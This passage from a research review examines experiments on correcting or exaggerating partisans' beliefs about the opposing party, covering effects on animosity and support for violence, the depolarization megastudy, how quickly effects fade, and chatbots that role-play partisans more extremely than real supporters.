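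Ruggeri and colleagues (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of these experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries. The correction worked in 25 of those countries, as Druckman notes in *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (2022). This is the best evidence that corrections can work outside the United States. Like the original experiments, the replication concerns the motives people attribute to opponents, which isn't the same as dislike. A Republican could decide that Democrats aren't being deliberately obstructive and still rate them at 20 degrees.

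### Correcting beliefs about violence and undemocratic acts

Some people support political violence because they expect the other side to use it first. Learning that most people in the other party oppose violence should make them less supportive of it, whether or not they come to like that party more.

Mernyk and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans' Support for Partisan Violence*, tested whether correcting partisans' beliefs about the other side reduces their own support for violence, in a series of studies with 4,741 participants in total. According to Druckman, partisans overestimated the other side's support for violence by 245% to 442%, and a correction reduced their own support by 29% to 44%. The effect was still present about a month later. Druckman also describes a study in which Braley and colleagues asked about seven violations of democratic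 norms, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party. People thought that most members of the other party would probably commit more than five of the seven, but the real average was 1.35. Correcting this belief reduced people's own willingness to violate the norms by 25%.

Druckman then asked what happens when people hear something that conflicts with the correction, as they usually would outside an experiment. In July 2022, 1,384 partisans guessed how an average out-partisan would answer questions about violence, such as whether it is acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders. Some of them then saw their guesses next to out-partisans' real answers from a survey the month before. Everyone then answered the same questions for themselves. Participants repeated the procedure for undemocratic acts, such as banning the other party's rallies.

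Two groups saw the correction along with something that undermined it. One read a short paragraph about how unreliable polls can be, which mentioned their poor performance in the 2020 election. The other read an unflattering claim about the out-party. Democrats, for example, learned of a poll in which most Republicans said the January 6 rioters were protecting democracy. The average scores were as follows, on scales from 0 to 100:

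| | No correction | Correction only | Correction and doubt about polls | Correction and unflattering claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for violence | 14.9 | 9.0 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| Support for undemocratic acts | 27.9 | 18.0 | 26.1 | 24.4 |

In Druckman's 2023 study, *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, the correction reduced support for violence and undemocratic acts when people saw nothing else. The published standard deviations imply a d of about 0.3 for violence and just under 0.5 for undemocratic acts, which are large effects for a few lines of text. Doubt about polls removed 94% of the effect on violence and 82% of the effect on undemocratic acts. The unflattering claim removed about two thirds of each.

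The results also suggest that people can change their beliefs about the other party without changing their own attitudes. After the part about violence, participants guessed out-partisans' support for undemocratic acts. The group that had seen no correction guessed 58 on average. The group that had seen the violence correction guessed 49, as did the group that had also read the paragraph doubting polls. Druckman suggests that the violence correction carried over to these guesses. If so, the people who read the paragraph doubting polls came to think better of the other party, yet their own support for violence stayed almost the same.

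The design of the experiment may explain this. Participants answered questions about themselves right after seeing other people's low scores on the same questions. They may have used those scores as a guide to what a reasonable answer looks like, and the paragraph about polls may have made them rely on the scores less. If so, part of the correction's effect came from the survey format, and an assistant's description of partisans in an ordinary conversation wouldn't reproduce that part.

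### Dislike responds less than other attitudes

Hostility can mean disliking the other party, supporting undemocratic acts against it or supporting violence, and these don't always change together. In *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators' Support for Undemocratic Practices*, Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) gave state legislators a correction. Their support for undemocratic acts fell from 11.3 to 7.8, and their animosity toward the other party fell from 64.4 to 59.6. The evidence for the drop in animosity is weaker, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

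In Druckman's experiment with the public, people who rated the out-party 10 degrees warmer even supported violence about 1.3 points more, after he controlled for their other attitudes and characteristics. Mernyk and colleagues had found a similar pattern, which Druckman calls puzzling. It's only a correlation, but it means that researchers can't treat a drop in support for violence as evidence of a drop in dislike.

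Correcting a belief about the other party seems to change an attitude most when the belief and the attitude are about the same thing. People support violence less when they are told that the other party's supporters oppose it. Telling people who belongs to the other party, or what its supporters think, has a weaker effect on how much they like it. An assistant that makes Republicans sound more right-wing than they are would have to increase dislike in this less direct way, by changing what people think Republicans believe.

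*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) is the most serious challenge to the idea that these beliefs matter much. The researchers combined 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and judged the evidence for corrections to be weak. In new experiments with 2,846 people, they changed beliefs about the out-party's demographics, its policy views and its support for undemocratic acts. These changes had no consistent effect on dislike or on support for violence or undemocratic acts. The result on policy views is especially relevant because language models' exaggeration is best documented there.

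Bursztyn and Yang (2021) were more positive. In *Misperceptions about Others*, they reviewed research from many fields and found that correcting what people believe about others generally works as intended. But their review covers much more than party politics, so the results of Dias and colleagues should count for more here.

Dias and colleagues also used survey data on 9,810 people to show that beliefs about the other party vary a lot when the same people are asked again. They argue that such weakly held beliefs are unlikely to cause much hostility, and that for many people, ordinary variation over a month would be larger than the effect of a correction. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the effect Mernyk and colleagues still found after a month. Random changes in individual answers mostly cancel out in a group's average, so a correction could shift the average even if no single person's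 belief was stable. Exaggeration by an assistant with millions of users could shift the average in the same way.

The experiments could also have missed a small effect. As a rough guide, the smallest effect that an experiment can detect four times out of five is:

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

where n is the number of people in each of two groups. If all 2,846 participants had been in just two groups of 1,423, the smallest such d would have been about 0.1. With an SD of 20 degrees, that is about 2 degrees on the thermometer. Splitting people among more groups raises this threshold, though measuring their feelings beforehand can lower it. The findings therefore make it unlikely that these beliefs have a large effect on dislike, but a difference of a degree or so could easily have gone unnoticed.

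### Experiments in the harmful direction

People accept exaggerated portrayals of a party even from sources with an obvious motive. Somer-Topcu and Tavits (2020) found in two studies with different designs that when rival parties distort a party's position, voters, even the party's own supporters, perceive that position less accurately. An AI assistant isn't competing in elections, so users might have less reason to be suspicious of it.

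Accurate portrayals can also mislead. In *Generically partisan*, Novoa, Echelbarger and colleagues (2023) studied generic claims, such as "Democrats favor affirmative action," which attribute a view to a whole party without specifying how many of its supporters hold it. Their three studies, with 1,767 participants, examined when people accept such claims, how they remember them and what they infer from them. People accepted a generic claim if they thought it was truer of that party than of the other, even when they believed well under half of the party held the view. This resembles the stereotyping rule of Bordalo and colleagues.

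More careful wording has limited benefit. *Generic statements widen the divide between political parties* (University of Michigan, 2023) explains that people often remember a qualified statement as a generic one. When they read a generic claim containing new information about one party, they also assume that it doesn't apply to the other. Suppose an assistant correctly reports that 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a new rail line. A user might later remember only that Democrats support it and conclude that Republicans don't, which exaggerates the difference between the parties.

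In the third study, generic claims pushed people's estimates of the two parties further apart than more careful claims did. An assistant that writes "Republicans believe" would probably mislead users more than one that writes "about 55% of Republicans believe," although both wordings can mislead. Novoa and colleagues measured beliefs about the parties, not dislike of them, so their findings support the claim that wording affects those beliefs but not the claim that this increases hostility.

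*Who is the Party?* (2025) presented partisans with individual members of the out-party whose views either fitted the stereotype or went against it. The idea is that people form an impression of a group from the members who come to mind most easily. Participants who encountered the atypical members afterward saw the out-party as more moderate and felt warmer toward it than those who encountered the typical ones. They didn't need statistics to change their views. A single imitation Republican written by an assistant is much more like one of these individual members than like a table of survey results.

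The reported difference is between the two kinds of example, so stereotypical members may have made people colder, atypical members may have made them warmer, or both. Which of these happened matters a great deal for estimating the harm that caricatures do, but it may not matter much to a company deciding how its assistant should imitate partisans, since the assistant has to portray someone.

News coverage is closer to everyday experience. In experiments published in 2016, Levendusky and Malhotra found that reading about how polarized the country is led people to exaggerate the divide and dislike the opposing party more, though it also made their own policy views more moderate. Such coverage isn't limited to partisan media, so Heseltine, von Hohenberg and colleagues treat it as a separate influence in *Effects of Over-Time Exposure to Partisan Media and Coverage of Polarization* (2025). An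 assistant summarizing American politics could easily repeat the theme while staying neutral between the parties. But articles about polarization also describe conflict, which may make readers dislike the other party regardless of what they think its supporters believe.

In the most direct test of whether more negative beliefs about the out-party increase hostility, Dias and colleagues showed some people false statistics that made the out-party look worse than they already thought it was. Participants changed their beliefs to match, but their dislike of the out-party and their support for violence and undemocratic acts stayed about the same. If this result holds more widely, an assistant could badly mislead its users about the other party without changing how they feel about it.

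It may not hold for more vivid material. *Misinformation Fuels Out-Group Hostility, Corrections Often Fail*, a summary of research by Daxecker, Fjelde and Prasad, reports that misinformation can make people more hostile to rival groups and that corrections often don't reverse this. A false story about something a group has done may anger people in a way that an inflated percentage doesn't. An assistant that imitates a partisan full of contempt for the user's side could have an effect closer to that of the false story.

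### Whether exaggeration does the opposite of a correction

If a correction makes people 3 degrees warmer toward the other party, an equally strong exaggeration may not make them 3 degrees colder. There are several reasons to doubt that it would, and most of them, though not all, suggest that exaggeration has a smaller effect.

One reason is that most people already exaggerate, so a correction usually surprises them more than a caricature would. A simple model of how people respond to a message is:

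change in belief = w × (what the message claims − what the person already believes)

Here w is the weight a person gives the message, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they accept it completely. In Ahler and Sood's experiment, people's errors shrank by 78%, so w was about 0.78. Their national survey found that Americans thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when the true figure was 6%. At that weight, a correction would lower the estimate of someone who believes 32% by about 20 points. If an assistant instead told them the figure was 40%, their estimate would rise by only about 6 points. Even if dislike changed in proportion to belief, the exaggeration would change it less than a third as much as the correction.

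By the same calculation, however, someone who starts with an accurate estimate of 6% and hears 40% would raise their estimate by 27 points. Ahler and Sood found that people who follow politics less closely have more accurate beliefs about who supports each party. Users with little interest in politics could therefore be the most vulnerable to harm, although they may also be the least likely to ask an assistant about it.

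Another common argument, that feelings toward the other party are already too cold to get much colder, is true of anyone who rates the out-party at 0. It's less convincing for the average person, since Ahler and Sood's control group rated the out-party at about 27. On their social distance scale, where 100 is the most distant, the control group averaged 66 and 93% of partisans scored between 50 and 100. Because hardly anyone is happy about having close ties with the other side, people had more room in practice to become more distant than less distant. Support for violence has even more room to rise. It averaged 15 out of 100 in Druckman's experiment, so a correction could lower the average by at most 15 points, while exaggeration could raise it by up to 85.

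People might also trust an assistant less than a survey, in which case w would be smaller. Druckman's results show that a little doubt can easily cancel a correction's effect on attitudes. However, he also argues that people find a message more persuasive when it fits what they already believe, and an unflattering portrait of the other party usually does. People will also soon hear politicians and commentators contradict a correction, but they will hear plenty that confirms an exaggeration. An exaggeration's effect could therefore last longer than a correction's, even if it is smaller at first.

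Corrections may also work partly by showing people that they were wrong, which might make them less sure of their other opinions about the out-party. Exaggeration has no equivalent effect. In Ahler and Sood's experiment, about three quarters of the extra warmth appeared in people who had only made estimates and received no new facts. If thinking about the question made them warmer, there is no reason to expect a false answer to make them colder by the same amount.

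The most fundamental doubt is whether these beliefs cause dislike or result from it. People who already dislike Republicans may be quick to believe the worst of them. Participants don't seem to be giving extreme answers just to insult the other side, but even sincere beliefs can result from dislike. When Ahler and Sood offered some participants five extra cents for every estimate within 5 points of the truth, enough to nearly triple their pay, the estimates were as wrong as before.

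Exaggerated beliefs and animosity may increase each other, a vicious circle described in *Partisan Animosity as Blame* (2026), a review of research on hostility between partisans. Ordinary surveys can't easily separate the two effects, because they compare different people at one moment. *Why partisans feel hated* (2024) shows that what predicts which people feel more hated than others may differ from what predicts when the same person feels more hated than usual. For example, people who often post about politics might feel no more hated than others, yet feel more hated than usual at times when they post more.

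Experiments avoid this difficulty because researchers change the belief directly. Dias and colleagues found no consistent change in dislike when they made beliefs more accurate or less accurate. If exaggerated beliefs were a major cause of dislike, it should have fallen in the first case and risen in the second. The experiments with individual partisans and with news coverage suggest that richer portrayals can still affect feelings. In both, researchers gave people portrayals that were more like stories than numbers, and an assistant can do the same in conversation.

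## The megastudy and the durability of depolarization treatments

Experiments on partisan misperceptions are hard to compare because each research team chooses its own participants, questions and comparison group. For example, Ahler and Sood's correction appeared much more effective when compared with a control group than when compared with people who had only made estimates. If another team reports a smaller effect for a different correction, that correction may be weaker, or the team may have used a stricter comparison.

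A megastudy avoids this problem by testing many treatments in a single experiment. Researchers recruit everyone from the same population, randomly assign each person to one treatment or to a shared control group, and ask everyone the same questions. If one treatment lowers dislike by 10 points and another by 3, the difference comes from the treatments or from chance. But an unusual control group would distort every estimate in the same direction, so the control group needs to be much larger than the treatment groups.

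In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2024) studied 32,059 American partisans. Nearly every treatment reduced dislike of the out-party, including all six that mainly corrected a misperception. For the treatments they followed up, about a third of the effect remained after two weeks.

### How the megastudy worked

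The researchers put out an open call and received 252 ideas from 419 people in 17 countries. A panel of 29 experts helped them choose 25, including 18 that had not appeared in earlier research. The chosen ideas included short videos and articles, quizzes, a guided meditation and a trivia game played with a partner from the other party.

Participants came from online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. Quotas roughly matched the Democrats and Republicans in the sample to those in the population on age, gender, race and education. About 1,000 people received each treatment. The main control group of 5,601 people went straight to the final questions, and a second control group of 986 first read a neutral text about the three branches of government.

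The study had three main outcomes, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

- **Partisan animosity** combined a feeling thermometer, reversed so that higher numbers mean more dislike, with a game in which participants divided 50 cents between themselves and a stranger from the other party.
- **Support for undemocratic practices** covered statements such as that one's own party should not accept the results of elections it loses.
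- **Support for partisan violence** covered questions such as whether violence is justified if the other party wins more races.

The main control group averaged 68.1 on animosity, 26.5 on undemocratic practices and 10.8 on violence.

The game's results partly answer Fiorina's objection that respondents lose nothing by giving a cold thermometer rating. People in the control group gave away an average of 17.6 cents, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents, or 4.4 points on the 100-point scale. Thermometer ratings improved by an average of 5.0 points. Treatments that did well on one measure also tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.83), so the warmer ratings probably weren't just polite answers.

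### Which treatments worked best

Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity (by up to 10.5 points), six reduced support for undemocratic practices (by up to 5.8 points) and five reduced support for violence (by up to 2.8 points). The researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier for a small reduction to count as a success. The results in their earlier working paper, *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans' Democratic Attitudes* (2022), imply that two-sided tests would have lowered the first two counts by one each and left the third unchanged.

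According to the working paper, academics in the field had expected about 47% of the treatments to reduce animosity and 42% to reduce support for undemocratic practices. The actual figures were 92% and 24%.

The four treatments that reduced animosity most either introduced sympathetic people from the other side or emphasized an identity that both sides share:

| Treatment | Reduction in animosity (points) |
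|---|---|
| Video of people with opposing views getting along | 10.5 |
| Article about an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict | 10.2 |
| Article about a shared American identity | 9.2 |
| Videos of people talking about themselves | 9.0 |

The strongest treatment was a British beer commercial. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes how pairs of strangers who disagree about feminism, climate change or transgender people build a bar counter together. They then watch recordings of each other's opinions, and when given the choice to leave or talk over a beer, they all stay.

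Part of the video's measured effect may come from people dropping out. About 22% of the people assigned to it failed to finish the survey the first time, compared with under 2% of the main control group. If the people who most disliked the other party were the most likely to quit, those who remained would look warmer even if the video had no effect. The researchers adjusted for this statistically and persuaded many dropouts to answer the final questions. The video's effect was still large when those people were included, falling from 10.5 points to 9.0.

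The treatments that reduced dislike the most did little to reduce support for undemocratic practices or violence. The commercial had no clear effect on support for undemocratic practices, and the "exhausted majority" article slightly increased it. Across all 25 treatments, effects on dislike were only weakly correlated with effects on support for undemocratic practices (0.25) and not at all with effects on support for violence (−0.02). An assistant that made people dislike the other party more would therefore not necessarily increase their support for violence.

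Treatments that reduced dislike of the other party also tended to make people less willing to vote for candidates from their own party who break democratic rules; the two effects had a correlation of 0.56. Voelkel and colleagues suggest this is because abandoning such a candidate helps the other party win, which is harder to accept for someone who despises that party.

### The treatments that corrected misperceptions

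Six treatments mainly told people that they were wrong about the other party. The table shows how each changed the three outcomes, in points, compared with the main control group. Negative numbers are improvements.

| What participants learned | Animosity | Undemocratic practices | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties are closer on immigration, and dehumanize each other less, than people think (video) | −8.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
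| Few out-partisans support undemocratic acts | −6.1 | −5.8 | −1.6 |
| Out-partisans would not accept disasters, such as many COVID-19 deaths, to win an election | −6.0 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| The parties' views on eight policies overlap | −3.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| The parties are closer on policy than people guess (chatbot) | −3.3 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Out-partisans object less than people guess to self-serving moves by the participant's own party | −3.0 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
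| *Neutral text, for comparison* | −1.8 | −0.5 | +0.7 |

All six corrections reduced animosity by more than chance would explain. The average reduction was 5.0 points, about the same as the 4.7 points for all 25 treatments. Only the first two corrections in the table helped with undemocratic practices and violence. The correction about undemocratic acts reduced support for such acts more than any other treatment, and the video reduced support for violence more than any other. The correction about accepting disasters slightly increased support for undemocratic practices.

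The two policy corrections are the most relevant to the exaggeration found in language models. The chatbot, which predates ChatGPT, quizzed people on where the average Democrat and Republican stood on gun control, immigration and climate change, and then gave the right answers. It also told people that more than 70% of Americans agree on some questions about policing, the minimum wage and COVID-19.

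Even the chatbot's 3.3-point reduction in animosity may overstate the effect of more accurate beliefs. Reading a neutral text about the branches of government lowered animosity by 1.8 points, although the text was not meant to change anyone's view of the other party. Perhaps any calm task puts people in a slightly more generous mood. The chatbot lowered animosity by only about 1.5 points more than the neutral text did, and a rough calculation suggests that the true difference could be anywhere from about 0 to 3. When the researchers included the dropouts they had recovered, the neutral text's effect fell to 1.2 points and the chatbot's to 2.9, a difference of 1.7.

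The megastudy compared people who took a quiz and learned the answers with people who did nothing. It had no group that guessed without learning the answers, so it can't separate the benefit of learning the truth from the benefit of taking part in a quiz. This may help explain why Dias and colleagues found no consistent effect on dislike when they changed people's beliefs. The megastudy's groups were also large enough to detect small effects that other experiments might miss.

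### Why some corrections reduced dislike more than others

The three corrections with the largest effects on animosity concerned how out-partisans treat other people or what they would do to win. The policy corrections had about half as much effect. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* offers one explanation. It argues that successful treatments change how much people blame the other side, typically by giving them new information about it. Learning that Republicans oppose cheating in elections removes a reason to blame them, while learning that they are more moderate on gun control than expected may only make them seem less wrong.

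Six treatments can't establish this, because they also differed in format. The most effective one was a video in which Democrats and Republicans react to learning that they misjudged each other, so viewers saw likable people as well as facts. The correction about disasters included comments written by real out-partisans. The correction about undemocratic acts is better evidence because it relied on survey results, and it still lowered animosity by 6.1 points.

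Some treatments in other categories also included corrections. The article about a shared American identity said that most members of both parties reject violence and support democracy, contrary to what people think. The "exhausted majority" article said that people who watch more news have more exaggerated ideas of the other side. Changed beliefs may therefore account for some of these articles' 9 to 10 point effects, but the experiment can't separate that part from the effect of appealing to a common identity.

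### How much dislike a caricature could add

None of the 25 treatments tried to increase hostility, so any estimate of the harm from caricatures based on them has to assume that their effects also work in reverse. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that modern media probably increase animosity by showing people extreme versions of the other side and few sympathetic ones, but the megastudy didn't test that directly.

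A rough calculation shows how much exaggerated policy beliefs alone might increase dislike. Suppose the parties are really 1 point apart on an issue and people think they are 1.7 points apart, as in the data of Bordalo and colleagues. A complete correction would shrink the perceived gap by 0.7 points. An assistant that exaggerated as much as GPT-6.1 Sol's personas, with a gap ratio of about 2.2, would widen it by 0.5 points if users fully believed it, a change about 70% as large as the correction. The stronger policy correction reduced dislike by 3.4 points, so if dislike changed in proportion, the assistant would increase it by about 2.4 points. Subtracting the effect of the neutral text from the 3.4 points first lowers the estimate to about 1 point.

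The result depends heavily on how much people already exaggerate. In Jeoung and colleagues' data, people's gap ratio was only about 1.4. Starting from that ratio, the same assistant would change beliefs twice as far as a correction does and add 3 to 7 points of dislike. An assistant whose own gap ratio was 1.4 would add none.

The upper end of that range is hard to believe, because dislike didn't increase when Dias and colleagues showed people false statistics. Ordinary answers may also exaggerate less than personas do. For a user who accepts an exaggerated account of the other side's policy views, an increase of 1 or 2 points immediately after a conversation seems more realistic, and the increase could be zero.

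Portrayals of out-partisans as hostile or undemocratic could do more, but people's beliefs have limited room to worsen. Participants in the study by Braley and colleagues already expected more than five of seven possible violations of democratic norms, so their estimates could rise by fewer than two, about half the distance between their estimates and the truth. By the same reasoning, the 6.1-point effect of correcting beliefs about undemocratic acts implies at most about 3 points of added dislike.

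These estimates cover only beliefs about what out-partisans think or would do. The beer commercial's strong effect suggests that encountering a particular person can affect dislike more than facts about a group can, and an assistant imitating a contemptuous partisan provides an unpleasant encounter. The working paper found that treatments reduced animosity partly to the extent that they increased empathy with out-partisans and perceived similarity to them. That evidence is only correlational, but a hostile imitation could plausibly reduce both empathy and perceived similarity.

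### What was left after two weeks

About two weeks after the main survey, the researchers questioned 8,644 participants again. The follow-up covered ten treatments, including the seven with the largest effects on animosity. Six of the ten still reduced animosity. The share of the immediate effect that remained was 32% for animosity and only 7% for support for undemocratic practices. It was 53% for support for violence, but that figure comes from small effects, and only one treatment still clearly reduced support for violence.

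The working paper reports the effect of each treatment on animosity at both times, which allows a separate retention figure for each:

| Treatment | Immediate effect | After two weeks | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction about undemocratic acts | −6.1 | −3.4 | 56% |
| "Exhausted majority" article | −10.2 | −4.5 | 44% |
| Shared American identity | −9.2 | −4.0 | 43% |
| People with opposing views getting along | −10.5 | −4.1 | 39% |
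| Video correcting beliefs about division | −8.2 | −2.9 | 35% |
| People talking about themselves | −9.0 | −2.7 | 30% |
| Article on the benefits of empathy | −7.0 | −0.3 | 4% |

The correction about undemocratic acts kept the largest share of its effect. This might mean that people retain facts about the other side longer than a good mood, but the true effect after two weeks could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to nearly 6 points, and only about half of the people eligible for the follow-up took part. The correction's effect on support for undemocratic practices fell from 5.8 points to 0.6.

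Neither policy correction was among the ten treatments, so the megastudy offers no direct evidence on how long people stay warmer after learning that the other party's policy views are less extreme than they thought. If the 32% average applied to these corrections, the chatbot's 3.3 points would shrink to about 1.

### Pooled evidence on how quickly effects fade

In the most sceptical assessment, *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found an average reduction in animosity of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. That is very close to the megastudy's thermometer result. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), 75% of the reduction disappeared within a week, and almost all of it within two.

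Dartmouth also reports that the researchers consider the average gain small compared with the 7% rise in animosity between the 2016 and 2020 elections. But 5 points from a few minutes of reading or watching would undo most of that four-year rise. The stronger objection to the treatments is that the gain doesn't last.

Suppose that an effect fades at a constant rate, losing half of what remains in each equal period:

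share remaining = 0.5^(days passed ÷ half-life)

If 25% of an effect remains after 7 days, the half-life is 3.5 days and only 6% remains after 14. If 32% remains after 14 days, as in the megastudy, the half-life is about 8.5 days. A 5-point effect would shrink to 0.3 points after two weeks at the faster rate and to 1.6 at the slower one. The megastudy may have found slower fading because it followed up mostly strong treatments, while the pooled analysis also included weak ones. Effects may also fade quickly at first and then level off, in which case neither half-life would accurately predict the effect after a month.

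Sean Westwood, the senior author of the pooled analysis, also worked on the study by Dias and colleagues (*Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds*, 2024). The more hopeful results also come from overlapping teams, so neither group's papers are fully independent confirmation of its conclusions.

### Whether repetition makes the effects larger or longer

People use AI assistants repeatedly, so the effect of repeated exposure matters more here than the effect of a single video. Holliday and colleagues tested multiple exposures in two new experiments. According to Dartmouth, one gave some of its 3,500 participants several treatments in one sitting, and the other, with more than 5,000 participants, repeated a treatment over time as a "booster shot." Neither approach produced significantly larger or longer-lasting reductions in partisan hostility.

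That doesn't rule out a modest build-up. If 25% of an effect survives for a week and a second dose adds to what is left, two doses a week apart would produce an effect of 6.75 points, compared with 5.4 for one. With an SD of 20 degrees, the extra 1.35 points is a d of about 0.07, which would be hard to detect even with 2,500 people in each of two groups. Weekly doses would raise the effect just after each dose to at most 1.3 times that of a single dose. If the effect faded at the slower rate found in the megastudy, the limit would be 2.3 times. Both limits assume that later doses work as well as the first, which is doubtful because people may stop paying attention to a familiar message.

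Several of the megastudy's authors have found longer-lasting effects when treatments are repeated. In *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments*, Hall, Solomon and colleagues (2025) showed participants videos in which members of the two parties got along or learned the truth about each other's views. Participants watched one video a week for three weeks, and a smaller but still significant reduction in animosity remained two to four weeks later (Malka and Druckman, 2026, *The aspiration for scalable citizen-level interventions and the missing tests of countermessaging*).

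The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Hall and colleagues showed that some effect persists after three videos, while Holliday and colleagues asked whether repeated treatments work better than a single one. The effect of three videos could persist without lasting much longer than the effect of one good video.

James Druckman, who also worked on the megastudy, and Malka raise a different concern. People return from these experiments to surroundings full of partisan messages, and the two argue that researchers haven't tested how well the treatments hold up against messages that contradict them. Druckman's own experiment on support for violence had already shown that a contradictory message can easily cancel a correction.

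Those surroundings would tend to reinforce a caricature. But users would have heard many of the same claims without the assistant, so it would be responsible for less of their dislike.

Voelkel and colleagues never expected a single short treatment to produce lasting change. They think that probably requires stronger or repeated influences, such as the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Holliday and colleagues also conclude that individual treatments aren't enough, but emphasize the behavior of political leaders more. An assistant that millions of people consult every week is more like a social media algorithm than a five-minute video, and neither group has tested anything used so often or for so long.

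## Experiments with chatbots that speak for a party

In most experiments so far, people read or watched material researchers had prepared. A chatbot can instead speak as a member of the other party and answer whatever the user asks, which is closer to how an AI assistant might portray partisans. In recent experiments, Americans who talked to such a chatbot generally became warmer toward the other party, even when the chatbot's views were more extreme than those of the party's real supporters. Most of the added warmth faded within a week to a month. However, these chatbots were polite, and no published trial appears to have compared accurate and exaggerated AI portrayals of a party's supporters.

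### A chatbot more extreme than the people it represents

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, by Benjamin Lira Luttges and three colleagues, reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans in total. In the study most relevant to exaggeration, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans rated their agreement with six statements about the environment, such as "I am concerned about wasting the resources of our planet," on a scale from 1 to 5. They then guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer.

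Next they spent ten minutes asking a chatbot how the other party thinks about environmental policy. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed by a short prompt to answer as an American consumer who belonged to that party. Afterward, participants guessed again. The researchers also gave the chatbot the six statements to see how it would respond. Higher numbers in the table mean more concern for the environment.

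| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters' own average answer | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Average answer of the chatbot playing them | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| Other party's average guess before the chat | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| Average size of the error in those guesses | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| Average size of the error after the chat | 1.05 | 0.54 |

Both chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented, with a standardized difference (d) of about 0.6. The chatbots were 1.49 points apart, about 3.5 times the real gap of 0.42 points between the parties. Democrats exaggerated the gap even more, placing Republicans 1.99 points below Democrats' real average, which is 4.7 times the real difference.

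The conversations nevertheless made people's guesses more accurate, by 0.39 points on average. Participants also warmed toward the other party by 4.3 degrees, from 29.3 to 33.7. Democrats warmed by 5.1 degrees and Republicans by 3.5. About half of each group became warmer, most of the rest didn't change, and a minority became colder.

### When an exaggerated portrayal makes beliefs more accurate

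Lira Luttges and colleagues explain that a guide doesn't have to be right to be useful. It only has to be less wrong than the learner. The simple model used earlier for corrections makes this precise:

new belief = old belief + w × (portrayal − old belief)

As before, w is the weight the person gives the portrayal.

A Democrat who thinks Republicans average 2.16, as the Democrats in this study did, and who gives the chatbot's 3.08 a weight of 0.5 would move to a new belief of 2.16 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 2.62. The true average is 3.73, so the error would shrink from 1.57 points to 1.11, because the chatbot's portrayal, though wrong, lay between the old belief and the truth.

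A Democrat who already had a fairly good idea of Republicans might put them at 3.40. The chatbot's 3.08 is further from the truth in the same direction. If this Democrat gives the chatbot the same weight, the new belief is 3.24 and the error grows from 0.33 points to 0.49, even though the same chatbot made the other Democrat's belief more accurate.

The formula can also be written in terms of errors, counting an estimate above the truth as positive and one below it as negative:

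new error = (1 − w) × old error + w × portrayal's error

For any w above 0, this has the following consequences:

- A portrayal closer to the truth than the user's old belief makes the user more accurate.
- A portrayal that errs in the same direction as the user, but by more, makes the user less accurate.
- A portrayal that errs by more but in the opposite direction makes the user more accurate only if w is less than 2a ÷ (a + b), where a is the size of the user's old error and b is the size of the portrayal's error. With a larger w, the user overshoots the truth by more than they originally missed it.

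Being less wrong than the learner is therefore enough to help, but it isn't strictly necessary.

### Why Republicans also became more accurate

The Republicans in the study seem to contradict the explanation. Their average guess about Democrats was only 0.19 points from the truth, while the chatbot was 0.43 points off. Using it should apparently have made them less accurate, but they became more accurate too.

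Part of the answer is that the errors ran in opposite directions. Republicans on average slightly underestimated how much Democrats care about the environment (a = 0.19), and the chatbot overstated it (b = 0.43). The average guess therefore improves at any weight on the chatbot below 0.61. At a weight of 0.25, it would rise from 3.96 to about 4.11, which is almost exactly right.

Republicans' guesses about Democrats also varied widely, with an SD of 0.93. Individual guesses missed by 0.70 points on average, but the average guess was far more accurate than most of them because guesses that were much too high partly canceled out guesses that were much too low. If the guesses followed a bell curve, about 65% of Republicans started out further from the truth than the chatbot was.

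About 17% would have started between the truth and the chatbot's position, and the formula predicts that they became less accurate. An assistant can thus improve the average user's picture of a party while misleading about one user in six, which a company would miss if it checked only the average.

The result also depends on the subject. Democrats were so wrong about Republicans' environmental views that even an exaggerated portrayal was closer to the truth than what they believed. On a subject where people's beliefs are more accurate, a chatbot with the same bias could do harm. In another study, Lira Luttges and colleagues had participants discuss immigration, but they didn't measure beliefs about the other party's views.

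### Reasons for caution about the change in beliefs

This study had no control group, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the improvement. Random changes in people's answers are an unlikely explanation, because they would make some guesses better and others worse without reducing the average error. But participants were told to learn what the other party thinks, and they answered the same questions again right afterward. Some may have repeated what the chatbot seemed to imply without believing it. Others may have become less sure and moved toward the middle of the scale, which would have improved most Democrats' guesses whatever the chatbot said. The paper advises more caution about these belief changes than about the changes in warmth that it tested against control groups.

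The benchmark may also be inaccurate. It comes from about 250 people in each party, recruited online, who rated their own concern for the planet. Many people want to see themselves as environmentally responsible, so Republicans may have overstated their concern. If so, both the Republican chatbot and the Democrats were closer to the truth than they seemed.

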